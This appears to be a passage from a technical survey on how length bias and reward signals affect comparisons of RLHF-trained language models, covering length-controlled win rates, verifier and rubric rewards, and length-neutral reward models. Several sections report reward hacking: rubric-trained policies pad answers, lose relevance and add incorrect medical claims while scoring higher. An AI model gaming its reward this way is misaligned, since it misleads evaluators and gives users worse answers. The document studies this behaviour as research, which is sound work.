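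Dubois and colleagues tried a coarse method similar to matching, which averages the model's win rates on two groups of prompts, those where its answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter. The method's correlation with the human ranking was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the regression. It was also much easier to manipulate. The truncation trick raised a model's win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. This happens because a few well-chosen prompts can determine the win rate in a group that is nearly empty.

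Both methods struggle when one run's answers are almost always longer than the other's. Suppose a run's answers exceed a baseline of about 2,000 characters by 800 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 200. On 95 percent of prompts, d / s lies between 2 and 6, where tanh is between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then almost the same for every prompt, so the regression has little evidence to separate the effect of length from the run's strength. The penalty on φ tends to shift the effect of length into the estimate of strength, which leaves much of the advantage of length uncorrected. Matching answers to within 25 percent in length would keep only about 54 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with a standard error of about 7 points. That large error at least shows that the data contain few fair comparisons, whereas the regression still produces a number that looks precise.

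Style control handles this case a little better because it estimates one length coefficient from every model's comparisons, so the coefficient can come from models whose lengths do overlap. But it has the same weakness as a joint slope for reward scores, because the two runs' extra words may not affect the judge the way other models' extra words do.

For AdapAlpaca, researchers had GPT-4 write sets of reference answers, changing only the word limit between sets. They scored each set against AlpacaEval's original answers, which averaged 364 words.

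| Average length in words | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works as intended up to about 700 words, bringing the win rates close to 50 percent. For the longest answers, it turns a clear win into a clear loss. Those answers may have been worse, since their uncorrected win rate is also slightly lower than that of the 708-word set. But a fall of 18 points is suspicious, and few of the original answers can have been long enough to show how a 900-word answer fares against one of equal length.

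*MeditronFO* (2026) had the same difficulty with matching answers by length. The researchers fine-tuned several language models on medical data and compared each with its starting model on 516 questions. For four of the models, the two answers were within 20 percent of each other in length on only 6 to 50 questions. The standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 questions and 20 with 6, so the researchers concluded that the check had little power.

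When length matching and regression are both available, it makes sense to run both. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) did so for AlpacaEval comparisons with three recent LLM judges, matching answers to within 25 percent of the baseline's length and, separately, using a logistic regression. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B and gave longer answers, but length probably doesn't explain the result, because every judge favored Qwen3-Next-80B with or without either correction.

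Qwen3-235B also beat Claude Opus 4.5 according to all three judges, but its answers averaged 2,577 characters, compared with 1,471 for Opus. After correcting for length, the winner depended on the method and the judge, and two judges preferred Opus on the matched prompts. In a third case, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above Flash on matched prompts but below it in the regression. Each model was matched to the baseline, not to the other model, so the two matched win rates may also come from different prompts.

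### Whether equal length is the right comparison

People often want the information that longer answers contain. In the AdapAlpaca study, they preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones 62 percent of the time and its concise answers only 11 percent of the time. A concise answer would do better against a shorter one, but that doesn't make it more useful to the user. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the right length of a summary is part of the task, because it depends on how the reader trades brevity against coverage. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so holding length constant removes some of the benefit of reasoning.

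One reply is that equal-length comparison has a narrower purpose. A developer deciding which model to release should care about the answers users will receive, but a researcher comparing two reward signals may want to know whether one taught the policy anything besides writing more. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give more detail raised its ordinary win rate from 50 to 64 percent without any training, so a training run that gains 14 points by making answers longer hasn't achieved much.

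Another reply is that judges favor long answers more than people do, so correcting for length brings the results closer to human opinion. The evidence for this is mixed. The correction improved AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena, whose voters were free to reward length. But in the AdapAlpaca study, GPT-4's uncorrected win rates were within about 5 points of people's, and people chose concise answers even less often than GPT-4 did.

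The two findings are compatible if the value of extra words depends on why the model wrote them. When someone asks GPT-4 for more detail, most of what it adds is useful. Models on a public leaderboard may have learned to write more because the judge rewarded it, and their extra words could be much less useful. In that case, a single length coefficient can't be right for both. Policies trained against a reward model that favours length are probably more like the leaderboard models. This is a reason to correct their win rates, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be.

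A length-controlled win rate alone can't show whether the extra length in a particular run's answers was useful. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored poorly on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The researchers think the length correction is the likely cause, since this policy's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the run they compared it with. The low score could mean that the correction removed credit for useful content, or that the extra 200 characters were worth little.

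A more informative experiment would instruct the run with shorter answers to match the other run's length, then compare the two on the same prompts. If the longer run's lead disappears, an instruction could have replaced the part of its training that produced the lead. If the lead remains, the longer run's extra words are better than those the shorter run adds when instructed. The instruction might make the shorter run write unnaturally, so it would be worth repeating the test with the longer run instructed to be brief.

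## Comparing runs trained on verifiers, reward models and rubrics

Two training runs with different reward signals usually differ in their prompts too. A verifier needs questions with reference answers, such as competition mathematics problems, while a reward model can score an answer to almost any request. If the model trained with a reward model writes better chat answers, the reason may be that it trained on more chat prompts. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effects of prompts and reward by varying them independently.

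### Same recipe, different prompts and rewards

Most of the runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained language model. Every run used PPO to train on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes, with the same optimizer settings and no KL penalty. The prompts came from three pools: competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science and engineering, and chat requests. A rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers, and a small verifier model checked the web answers. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Chat requests have no reference answers, so no run could use a verifier on them.

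In the table, the MATH500 column gives the percentage of 500 mathematics problems solved, and the last column gives the median length of an AlpacaEval answer in tokens. Another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, ordinary | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | not reported | 4.3 | 26.5 | 668 |
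| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 | about 440 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 65.8 | 400 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 65.9 | about 440 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 53.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 | 528 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 68.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 | 665 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 79.4 | 729 |

Accuracy in mathematics hardly depended on the training signal. The chat run scored within a point of the mathematics verifier run, even though only 4.4 percent of the chat run's prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The runs differed far more in chat, where the chat run scored 61.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and the mathematics verifier run scored 29.9.

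In Yin and colleagues' experiment, replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added 4.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model and switching from mathematics to chat prompts added another 26.9. On web prompts, which leave more room for differences in explanation, changing the reward added 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. Their results don't establish this, because the experiment didn't include a run on chat prompts with another signal, such as a rubric, which might also have done well.

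The verifier runs also improved a great deal at chat, perhaps partly because they learned to finish their answers. The model hit the 4,096-token limit on about a quarter of Arena-Hard prompts before training, and on 3 percent after training on the mathematics verifier.

### How much of the gap is length

Length can't explain the 4.4-point difference on mathematics prompts, because the reward-model run wrote the shorter answers. It could explain part of the much larger gap between the chat run, with a median of 729 tokens, and the mathematics verifier run, with about 440. Length control reduces the AlpacaEval gap between them from 38.0 points to 31.3. On Arena-Hard, style control lowers the chat run from 79.4 to 77.0 and the verifier run from 64.2 to 62.8, which narrows the gap by only one point. These results are good evidence for Yin and colleagues' claim that the gap between these two runs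 is not an artifact of length or style.

The finer ranking of the runs is less certain. The run trained on half mathematics and half chat scored 68.1 on ordinary AlpacaEval, almost the same as the chat run's 68.8. Length control lowered the mixed run's score by 14.1 points and the chat run's by 7.6, although the chat run's answers were longer. This can happen because AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model.

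Length control lowered the chat run's score by 13.3 points after 10 passes through the prompts, but by only 7.6 points after 15. The run's length-controlled score rose by 16.1 points over that period, and 5.7 of those points came from the smaller correction. If length control had lowered the chat run's score by 14 points too, that score would have been about 55, barely above the mixed run's but still far above the verifier run's.

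### Judges with the same tastes as the reward

A judge with the same preferences as the training reward would also produce a gap that remains after controlling for length. Skywork's developers used both people and AI to curate its preference data, so the reward model may have learned some preferences that LLM judges share. Yin and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again.

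| Run | AlpacaEval, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Gemini ranked the runs in the same order but gave all of them lower scores. The chat run's lead over the mathematics verifier run shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval (length-controlled in both cases) and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard, though win rates close to zero leave less room for a gap. In log odds, the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, the AlpacaEval lead fell only from 1.31 to 1.05, while the Arena-Hard lead fell from 0.77 to 0.33. Yin and colleagues conclude that the advantage is not an artifact of the judge. The chat run did lead under both judges, but the size of its lead on Arena-Hard depends heavily on the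 judge.

Neither judge was an evaluator reward model. A researcher could add one from the same family as the training reward, such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, which was trained on the same preference data but started from a different language model. This could show that the chat run's gain in reward carries over to new prompts and doesn't depend on the quirks of one network. Scoring several answers per prompt could also show how strongly scores in this family rise with length.

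It would not show that the chat run's answers are better, because reward models trained on the same preferences tend to share errors, as in *Helping or Herding?* The same problem limits a test Yin and colleagues did run. They trained on chat prompts with two smaller Skywork models, and those runs scored 54.0 and 53.5 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, far above the verifier runs, but their rewards came from the same preference data.

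A same-family evaluator's shared errors should favour the chat run, so its result would be more informative if it scored the verifier run as high as the chat run. It would also be reasonable to use this evaluator to compare the two verifier runs, since neither was trained on a Skywork model.

Benchmarks scored by a program avoid the preferences that an LLM judge may share with a reward signal, and they can rank reward signals quite differently than a judge does. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B on 13,000 open-ended prompts with three reward signals: the same Skywork reward model, an LLM judge applying a rubric, and an LLM judge giving one overall score. GPT-4.1 judged the results on the two parts of Arena-Hard-v2, hard prompts and creative writing. The third benchmark, IFBench, uses a program to check whether answers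 follow precise instructions.

| Reward signal | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
| Reward model | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| LLM judge with a rubric | 33.1 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 4,125 |
| LLM judge, overall score | 32.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 4,248 |

The reward-model run won by 19 points on creative writing but came last on IFBench, below the policy it started from. The effect was larger with GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model. Training it on the reward model raised its score on hard prompts from 28.3 to 60.2 but lowered its IFBench score from 53.0 to 40.1. Following precise instructions is only one part of quality, but a comparison that relied on GPT-4.1's verdicts would not have shown this loss.

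### Four ways of handling length with one reward model

In their main experiment, Weng and colleagues kept the Skywork reward model and changed how training treated length. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average score of its group, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. The team compared four methods:

- Quality only uses the scores without any adjustment for length.
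- GR3, from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), divides each score by 1 + α × (the answer's length / the group's average length).
- GRLC, from NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), adds to the scores of the shorter answers in a group and subtracts from those of the longer ones.
- QGLAS, the team's own method, calculates advantages from the scores alone and then adds a bonus to some of the shorter answers.

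Adjusting the scores first can give a good answer a negative advantage. Suppose one answer scores 0.62 with 1,500 tokens and another scores 0.58 with 500. With α set to 0.3, GR3 changes the scores to 0.43 and 0.50, so training discourages the better answer. If a verifier had marked the first answer right and the second wrong, GR3 would change the scores to 0.69 and 0, and the right answer would still score higher. On stored answers, GR3 reversed the sign of 11.7 percent of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.3 percent after the team converted the same scores to pass or fail.

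QGLAS prevents these reversals:

adjusted advantage = advantage + λ × h

The value of h is above zero only if an answer has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average length of such answers. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is at most half that average. The strength λ is larger when the good answers have similar scores, so brevity acts mainly as a tiebreaker. In the example, the longer answer keeps its advantage of +0.02 and the shorter one gets no bonus.

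Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method using three random seeds, and chose settings that gave GR3, GRLC and QGLAS similar total lengths. The table includes scores from a second judge, Qwen3.5-397B.

| Method | Hard prompts, ordinary | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Hard prompts, second judge | Creative, ordinary | Creative, length-controlled | Creative, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
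| Before training | 15.63 | 15.03 | not reported | 16.53 | 18.93 | not reported |
| Quality only | 21.03 | 16.60 | 14.33 | 48.20 | 46.20 | 59.87 |
| GR3 | 17.07 | 14.07 | 11.13 | 45.47 | 44.47 | 56.40 |
| GRLC | 20.13 | 16.93 | 12.17 | 42.50 | 41.17 | 54.20 |
| QGLAS | 20.40 | 17.30 | 14.10 | 50.47 | 48.33 | 60.43 |

On hard prompts, length control lowers QGLAS's score from 20.40 to 17.30 and the quality-only run's from 21.03 to 16.60, which moves the quality-only run from first place to third. The bootstrap intervals for QGLAS and the quality-only run overlap, so the data don't establish which is better, as the team acknowledges.

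Length control changes the comparison with the starting policy more. On hard prompts, quality-only training gained 5.4 points without length control and 1.6 points with it. On creative writing, the gain fell from 31.7 to 27.3 points. Most of the gain on hard prompts therefore seems to come from longer answers, and most of the gain on creative writing from better ones, although length control may also have removed credit for useful detail on the hard prompts.

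In the paper's main result, QGLAS used 32 percent fewer tokens than the quality-only run while achieving 102 percent of its average gain across IFBench and the two parts of Arena-Hard-v2. GR3 and GRLC achieved about 75 percent of the quality-only run's gain at similar lengths. Creative writing accounts for about nine tenths of that gain, so this average is a poor measure of improvement on the other two benchmarks.

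The second judge gave lower scores on hard prompts and higher ones on creative writing, but it ranked the four methods in the same order as GPT-4.1 had without length control. This agreement doesn't resolve the question about length, because both judges may favour long answers and Weng and colleagues report no length-controlled scores for the second judge.

The most convincing test of QGLAS is its direct comparison with GR3 and GRLC, the other two length-control methods, because all three had total lengths within about 4 percent of each other. On a scale where 50 is a tie, GPT-4.1 scored QGLAS at 58.7 against GR3 and 55.1 against GRLC on hard prompts, and at 65.9 and 70.1 on creative writing. QGLAS scored above 50 for every seed. The team didn't run this test against the quality-only run, whose answers were much longer.

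### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

The token counts in this experiment include the reasoning Qwen3-4B writes before its answer. Users and judges usually see only the answer, so longer reasoning and longer answers affect a comparison differently.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. The policy's outputs quickly became longer, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, and the reward model scored only the final answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* therefore treats this growth as different from reward hacking. The reward model couldn't have rewarded the length of text it never received, though the extra reasoning may have improved the answers.

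NVIDIA still considered much of the reasoning unnecessary for chat and developed GRLC to reduce it. GRLC calculates the adjustment separately for reasoning and answer:

weight = 1 − (length − shortest in group) / (longest in group − shortest in group)

The method subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the score. The answer with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest visible text each get a further 0.5 if their quality is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30 percent without a loss of accuracy.

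A length correction can go in the wrong direction if it uses total length when the judge sees only the answer. Suppose run A writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, while run B writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 700-token answer. A's total output is about twice as long as B's, but its answer is shorter. A correction based on total length would penalize A, even though any preference the judge has for longer answers would have helped B.

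Something similar may be hidden in the QGLAS figures. On hard prompts, the QGLAS policy averaged 5,379 tokens and the starting policy 6,823. A length correction based on these totals should have lowered the starting policy's score more, but the correction lowered that score by 0.6 points and the QGLAS policy's by 3.1. The most likely explanation is that the correction uses the length of the visible answer, and that training made visible answers longer even though the policy generated fewer tokens overall. Much of the reduction in tokens would then have come from reasoning that the judge never saw. Separate token counts for reasoning and answers would show whether this is correct.

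The problem doesn't arise in every study. Yin and colleagues trained and tested without hidden reasoning, so all their length differences were visible to the judge. The chat experiments in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 as policies, so GR3 was shortening visible answers. GR3's weaker results in the QGLAS comparison may be partly due to the switch to a reasoning policy.

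Hidden reasoning still affects compute use and can affect accuracy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a medium-effort mode that uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens than the regular mode, with accuracy about 9 percent lower. A run that reasons for longer may therefore give better answers of the same visible length, and a length correction should not remove that improvement.

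### Judging rubric-trained runs without the rubric

An evaluator that uses the same rubric as the training run will miss whatever the rubric omits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a policy trained on medical rubrics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared its answers with those of the starting policy. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4 percent when they did not.

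The judges without rubrics also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The answers became much longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the rubrics' heavy weight on the presence of content a plausible cause. They trained only one seed per setting, but the pattern appeared in all four of their main runs.

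*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking in a similar way, as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal that uses neither the training judge nor its rubrics. To counter this, it leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the same reversal to how the reward is calculated. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria an answer satisfies, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one requires sending the patient to emergency care. An answer that omits this loses 10 percent of the maximum reward, but it can more than recover that by satisfying two minor criteria.

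The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the emergency criterion belongs to a group of four, an answer that omits it loses 40 percent of the score. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B without hidden reasoning and scored its medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

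| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed rubric | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Summed rubric, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the summed-rubric policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric policy met both with a reply about half as long.

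Length alone doesn't explain the summed-rubric policy's low appropriateness scores. Halving its response limit made its answers 42 percent shorter but hardly raised the score, while the ProRubric policy scored almost ten points higher with answers longer than the shortened ones. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the starting policy's, so the test doesn't show how well the summed-rubric policy would score at the starting policy's length.

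Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which supports the researchers' explanation. That explanation is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' because a policy can compensate for a missed decision only if the rubric rewards extra content and doesn't penalize it enough. But ProRubric's answers still scored well below the starting policy's on appropriateness.

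### When judges without the rubric disagree

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared anonymous answers from trained and untrained policies as a check without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only pairs with the same winner in both. The table gives the *untrained* policy's win rate, with the standard deviation over three training seeds.

| Domain | Against summed rubric: DeepSeek | Against summed rubric: GPT | Against ProRubric: DeepSeek | Against ProRubric: GPT |
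|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 ± 13.2% | 93.6 ± 2.3% | 33.1 ± 11.5% | 80.2 ± 6.2% |
| Science | 1.2 ± 1.2% | 90.3 ± 9.0% | 1.6 ± 0.6% | 59.7 ± 2.1% |
| Dialogue | 24.3 ± 5.8% | 44.9 ± 6.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Writing | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 1.4 ± 1.6% | not reported | not reported |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained policy to the summed-rubric one. DeepSeek's preference is less certain than it looks, because the standard error over three seeds is about 8 points and almost a third of the pairs had no consistent winner. In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In science, the judges gave nearly opposite verdicts on the same answers.

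A follow-up test helps explain the disagreement. When DeepSeek judged redundancy separately, it passed at most 1 percent of the trained science answers it had preferred, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained ones. It evidently detected the padding but gave more weight to the extra completeness, whereas GPT-5.6-luna gave more weight to focus. Both verdicts involve assumptions about length, since the instructions told both judges to consider unnecessary length. Judging without a rubric avoids the rubric's omissions, but the judge still has to decide how much detail is worth reading.

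To limit the effect of length, the researchers generated new answers from the summed-rubric and ProRubric policies with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. DeepSeek preferred ProRubric in 83 percent of the decided medical pairs and 79 percent of the decided science pairs. The paper notes that answers under the same limit can still differ in length. At roughly four characters per token, the limit is about 8,000 characters, which is less than either policy's average medical answer, so it probably cut off many answers from both policies, and more from the summed-rubric policy. Some of ProRubric's wins could therefore come from having more complete endings.

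A judge related to the training judge made the gain look larger and the damage smaller. Doubao-mini had supplied the rewards, and the researchers scored the same medical answers with DeepSeek and with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as Doubao-mini. With Doubao-lite as the judge, training on the summed rubric raised coverage by 17.7 points and lowered appropriateness by 8.2. With DeepSeek, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1.

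### What repeated training can reveal

The medical results also varied considerably between training seeds. ProRubric beat the summed rubric in appropriateness by 15.5, 7.7 and 9.4 points for the three seeds, so the direction of the difference is reliable but its size is uncertain. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, ProRubric trailed by 3.5 and 5.6 points with two seeds and led by 6.6 with the third, so a comparison using only one seed could have favored either method.

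Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their Qwen3-4B configurations, the mixture of mathematics and chat. Its two runs scored 52.5 and 54.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. If other configurations vary by similar amounts, chance could account for a fair part of the 4.4 points gained by changing the reward on mathematics prompts, but not for the 31-point gap between the chat run and the mathematics verifier run. The 4.4-point gain is more credible because the same change also raised scores with two other starting models, from 35.6 to 39.1 with Qwen3-8B-Base and from 23.3 to 29.9 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

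Repeating training with different seeds doesn't protect against a judge's bias. On hard prompts, the quality-only run beat QGLAS by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 points with the three seeds, but after length control, QGLAS was ahead on average.

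## Reward models built to ignore length, and those that now penalize it

If a reward model ignored length, its scores would not need to be corrected for it. Researchers have tried several ways of training such models, and developers of some leading reward models now choose training data that discourages a preference for long answers. On mathematics problems, however, some of these newer models penalize padding so heavily that they often score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

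### Two scores from one network

An ordinary reward model turns the network's internal features of an answer into one score. In *ODIN* (2024), Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues had the network calculate two scores from the same features, Q for quality and L for length. They fitted the sum of the two to human preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

−log σ( [Q(winner) + L(winner)] − [Q(loser) + L(loser)] )

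This loss alone would not separate quality from length, because only the total matters. The team therefore added two more terms:

length loss = | correlation of Q with answer length | − correlation of L with answer length

overlap loss = | w(Q) · w(L) |

The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. Q and L are each a weighted sum of the features, with weights w(Q) and w(L). The overlap loss is zero when these two lists of weights are at right angles, which discourages the two scores from using the same information. A network could largely meet these goals by setting every weight in w(Q) to zero, so the team normalized the weights to prevent this.

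After training, the team discarded L and used only Q as the reward, hoping that L had captured the part of people's choices that length explains.

Chen and colleagues tested this on OpenAssistant with a reward model built on Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot. Kendall's tau between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
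|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. Given that figure and the accuracies in the table, the ordinary reward model must have scored the longer answer higher in about 78 percent of pairs, and ODIN in about 73 percent. ODIN therefore almost eliminated the correlation with length but kept more than half of the ordinary model's excess preference for longer answers, relative to people's. The likely reason is that ODIN's length loss calculates the correlation over batches that mix answers to different prompts. Like the correlation term in FiMi-RM, it controls only the pooled correlation.

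### Comparing whole frontiers

Chen and colleagues also proposed a way to compare training setups when length might influence the judge. The length of a policy's answers depends on settings such as the KL penalty and on when training stops, so comparing one policy from each setup may reveal little about the setups themselves. The team trained many policies with each reward model, varying these and other settings, and evaluated up to three saved versions from each run. They plotted each version's score against its average answer length. A version is on its setup's *frontier* if no other version from that setup scores higher with answers that are, on average, as short or shorter.

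The score came from GPT-4, which compared each version's answers with the starting policy's on 300 prompts:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts

Suppose two setups have these frontiers.

| Average length in tokens | Win score, setup A | Win score, setup B |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 58 | 52 |
| 240 | 61 | 57 |
| 260 | 62 | 64 |

A researcher who compared only A's 220-token version with B's 260-token version would conclude that B is six points better. The frontiers show that A is better for answers up to 240 tokens and B is slightly better at 260.

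ODIN's frontier was above the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens upward, both with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax. The starting policy averaged 220 tokens. Some runs with the ordinary reward model used a length penalty or a cap on the reward. The length penalty raised the frontier, but by less than ODIN did. Eight students compared answers from policies matched in average length and preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested.

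The main weakness of a regression is that it has to estimate how a policy would score at a length it seldom writes. A frontier avoids this by using policies that do write answers of that length. However, it requires many training runs, and GPT-4's other preferences still affect the scores.

A frontier keeps the highest scores, so a setup with more runs also has more chances of a lucky one. With 300 prompts, a win score has a standard error of up to about 6 points. The ordinary reward model had more runs in this comparison, which makes ODIN's lead more convincing. Anyone comparing just two runs could build a similar frontier with little extra compute by evaluating several saved versions of each, provided their lengths overlap.

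### Pairs that separate content from length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the reward model's training data, not its design. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites change only the length, for example by adding or deleting filler sentences. Others change only the content, for example by dropping a necessary detail or substituting a different fact.

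Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. Kim and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini shorten A to about B's length, and they count a flip if B scores higher than the shortened version. If more than half of the rewrites for a pair cause flips, they attribute the original preference to length. They did so for 47 percent of the pairs.

For these pairs, they added two kinds of training example. In one, B beats A′, which has the same length. In the other, A beats A″, a version of A with similar length but worse content. This gave 412,286 examples in total.

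The labels on the flipped pairs are questionable because they come from the reward model rather than from people. If shortening A removed something useful, B could be better than A′ and still worse than A. A classifier checked whether the rewrites kept their meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1 percent of them. "Same length" is also defined loosely. The extended version (2025) divides answers into five length ranges, one of which runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so two answers can count as equally long when one is twice the length of the other.

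Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter reward model on the new examples and compared it with the original model and with their own reimplementation of ODIN. They then trained a policy with each reward model. In the table, the second column covers Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, and the win rates are against Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred a much shorter answer | RewardBench accuracy | Policy's win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
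|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN, reimplemented | 46.3% | 49.6% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Fine-tuned on the new examples | 49.3% | 50.6% | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The new reward model produced a better policy, with answers about half as long. Brevity alone can't explain the improvement, because the ODIN policy's answers were just as short and much worse.

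The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with that success. Random guessing would score 50 percent in both accuracy columns, so the new reward model has lost its preference for long answers without learning to identify the better answer in these tests. On the harder RewardBench 2, the paper reports a rise from 25.0 to 27.6 percent, but the original model's five category scores average 29.3, so accuracy may have fallen. The examples with degraded content may have taught the reward model something that neither benchmark measures. Using a reward model with these accuracies as a judge would still be unwise, however well it worked in training.

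### Teaching a reward model what a length limit means

A reward model that ignores length completely can't tell whether an answer obeys a request for "100 words or less". Cai and colleagues wanted a reward model that used length only when the prompt asks for it. They tried the obvious method, which is to add length instructions to the prompts and train on pairs where one answer obeys and the other doesn't. The reward models learned the instructions quickly but became worse at judging quality.

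Their alternative keeps the answer the same and changes the prompt. If the preferred answer has 200 words, they add a limit that it breaks, such as 100 words, and train the reward model to score the answer lower with the limit than without it. For the rejected answer, they add a limit that it obeys and train the reward model to score it higher with the limit than without it:

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x with a broken limit, winner) ) − λ × log σ( r(x with an obeyed limit, loser) − r(x, loser) )

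The number λ balances the two parts, and training also includes the ordinary preference pairs.

Both parts were necessary, since accuracy with either one alone stayed close to that of an ordinary reward model. A reward model trained only on broken limits can lower its loss by giving a lower score whenever the prompt contains a limit, without checking the answer's length. The researchers observed this, as scores fell even for answers that obeyed the limit.

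The researchers measured accuracy on their length-balanced pairs, which GPT-4o had rewritten. Across six base models, ordinary reward models scored 54 to 61 percent, ODIN scored 56 to 68 percent, and the new method scored 70 to 73 percent. These scores are much better evidence of quality judgement than Kim and colleagues' benchmark results, although scores might differ on pairs written by people.

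Cai and colleagues then trained a small Qwen2 policy with PPO against reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. With the ordinary reward model, the trained policy had a win rate of 40.3 percent against the starting policy and an average response length of 597. The win rate rose to 45.0 percent with ODIN and 49.3 percent with the new method, while average length fell to 336 with ODIN and 277 with the new method. Even the best win rate is just below 50 percent, so unless ties were common, the new method kept training from making the policy worse but did not improve it.

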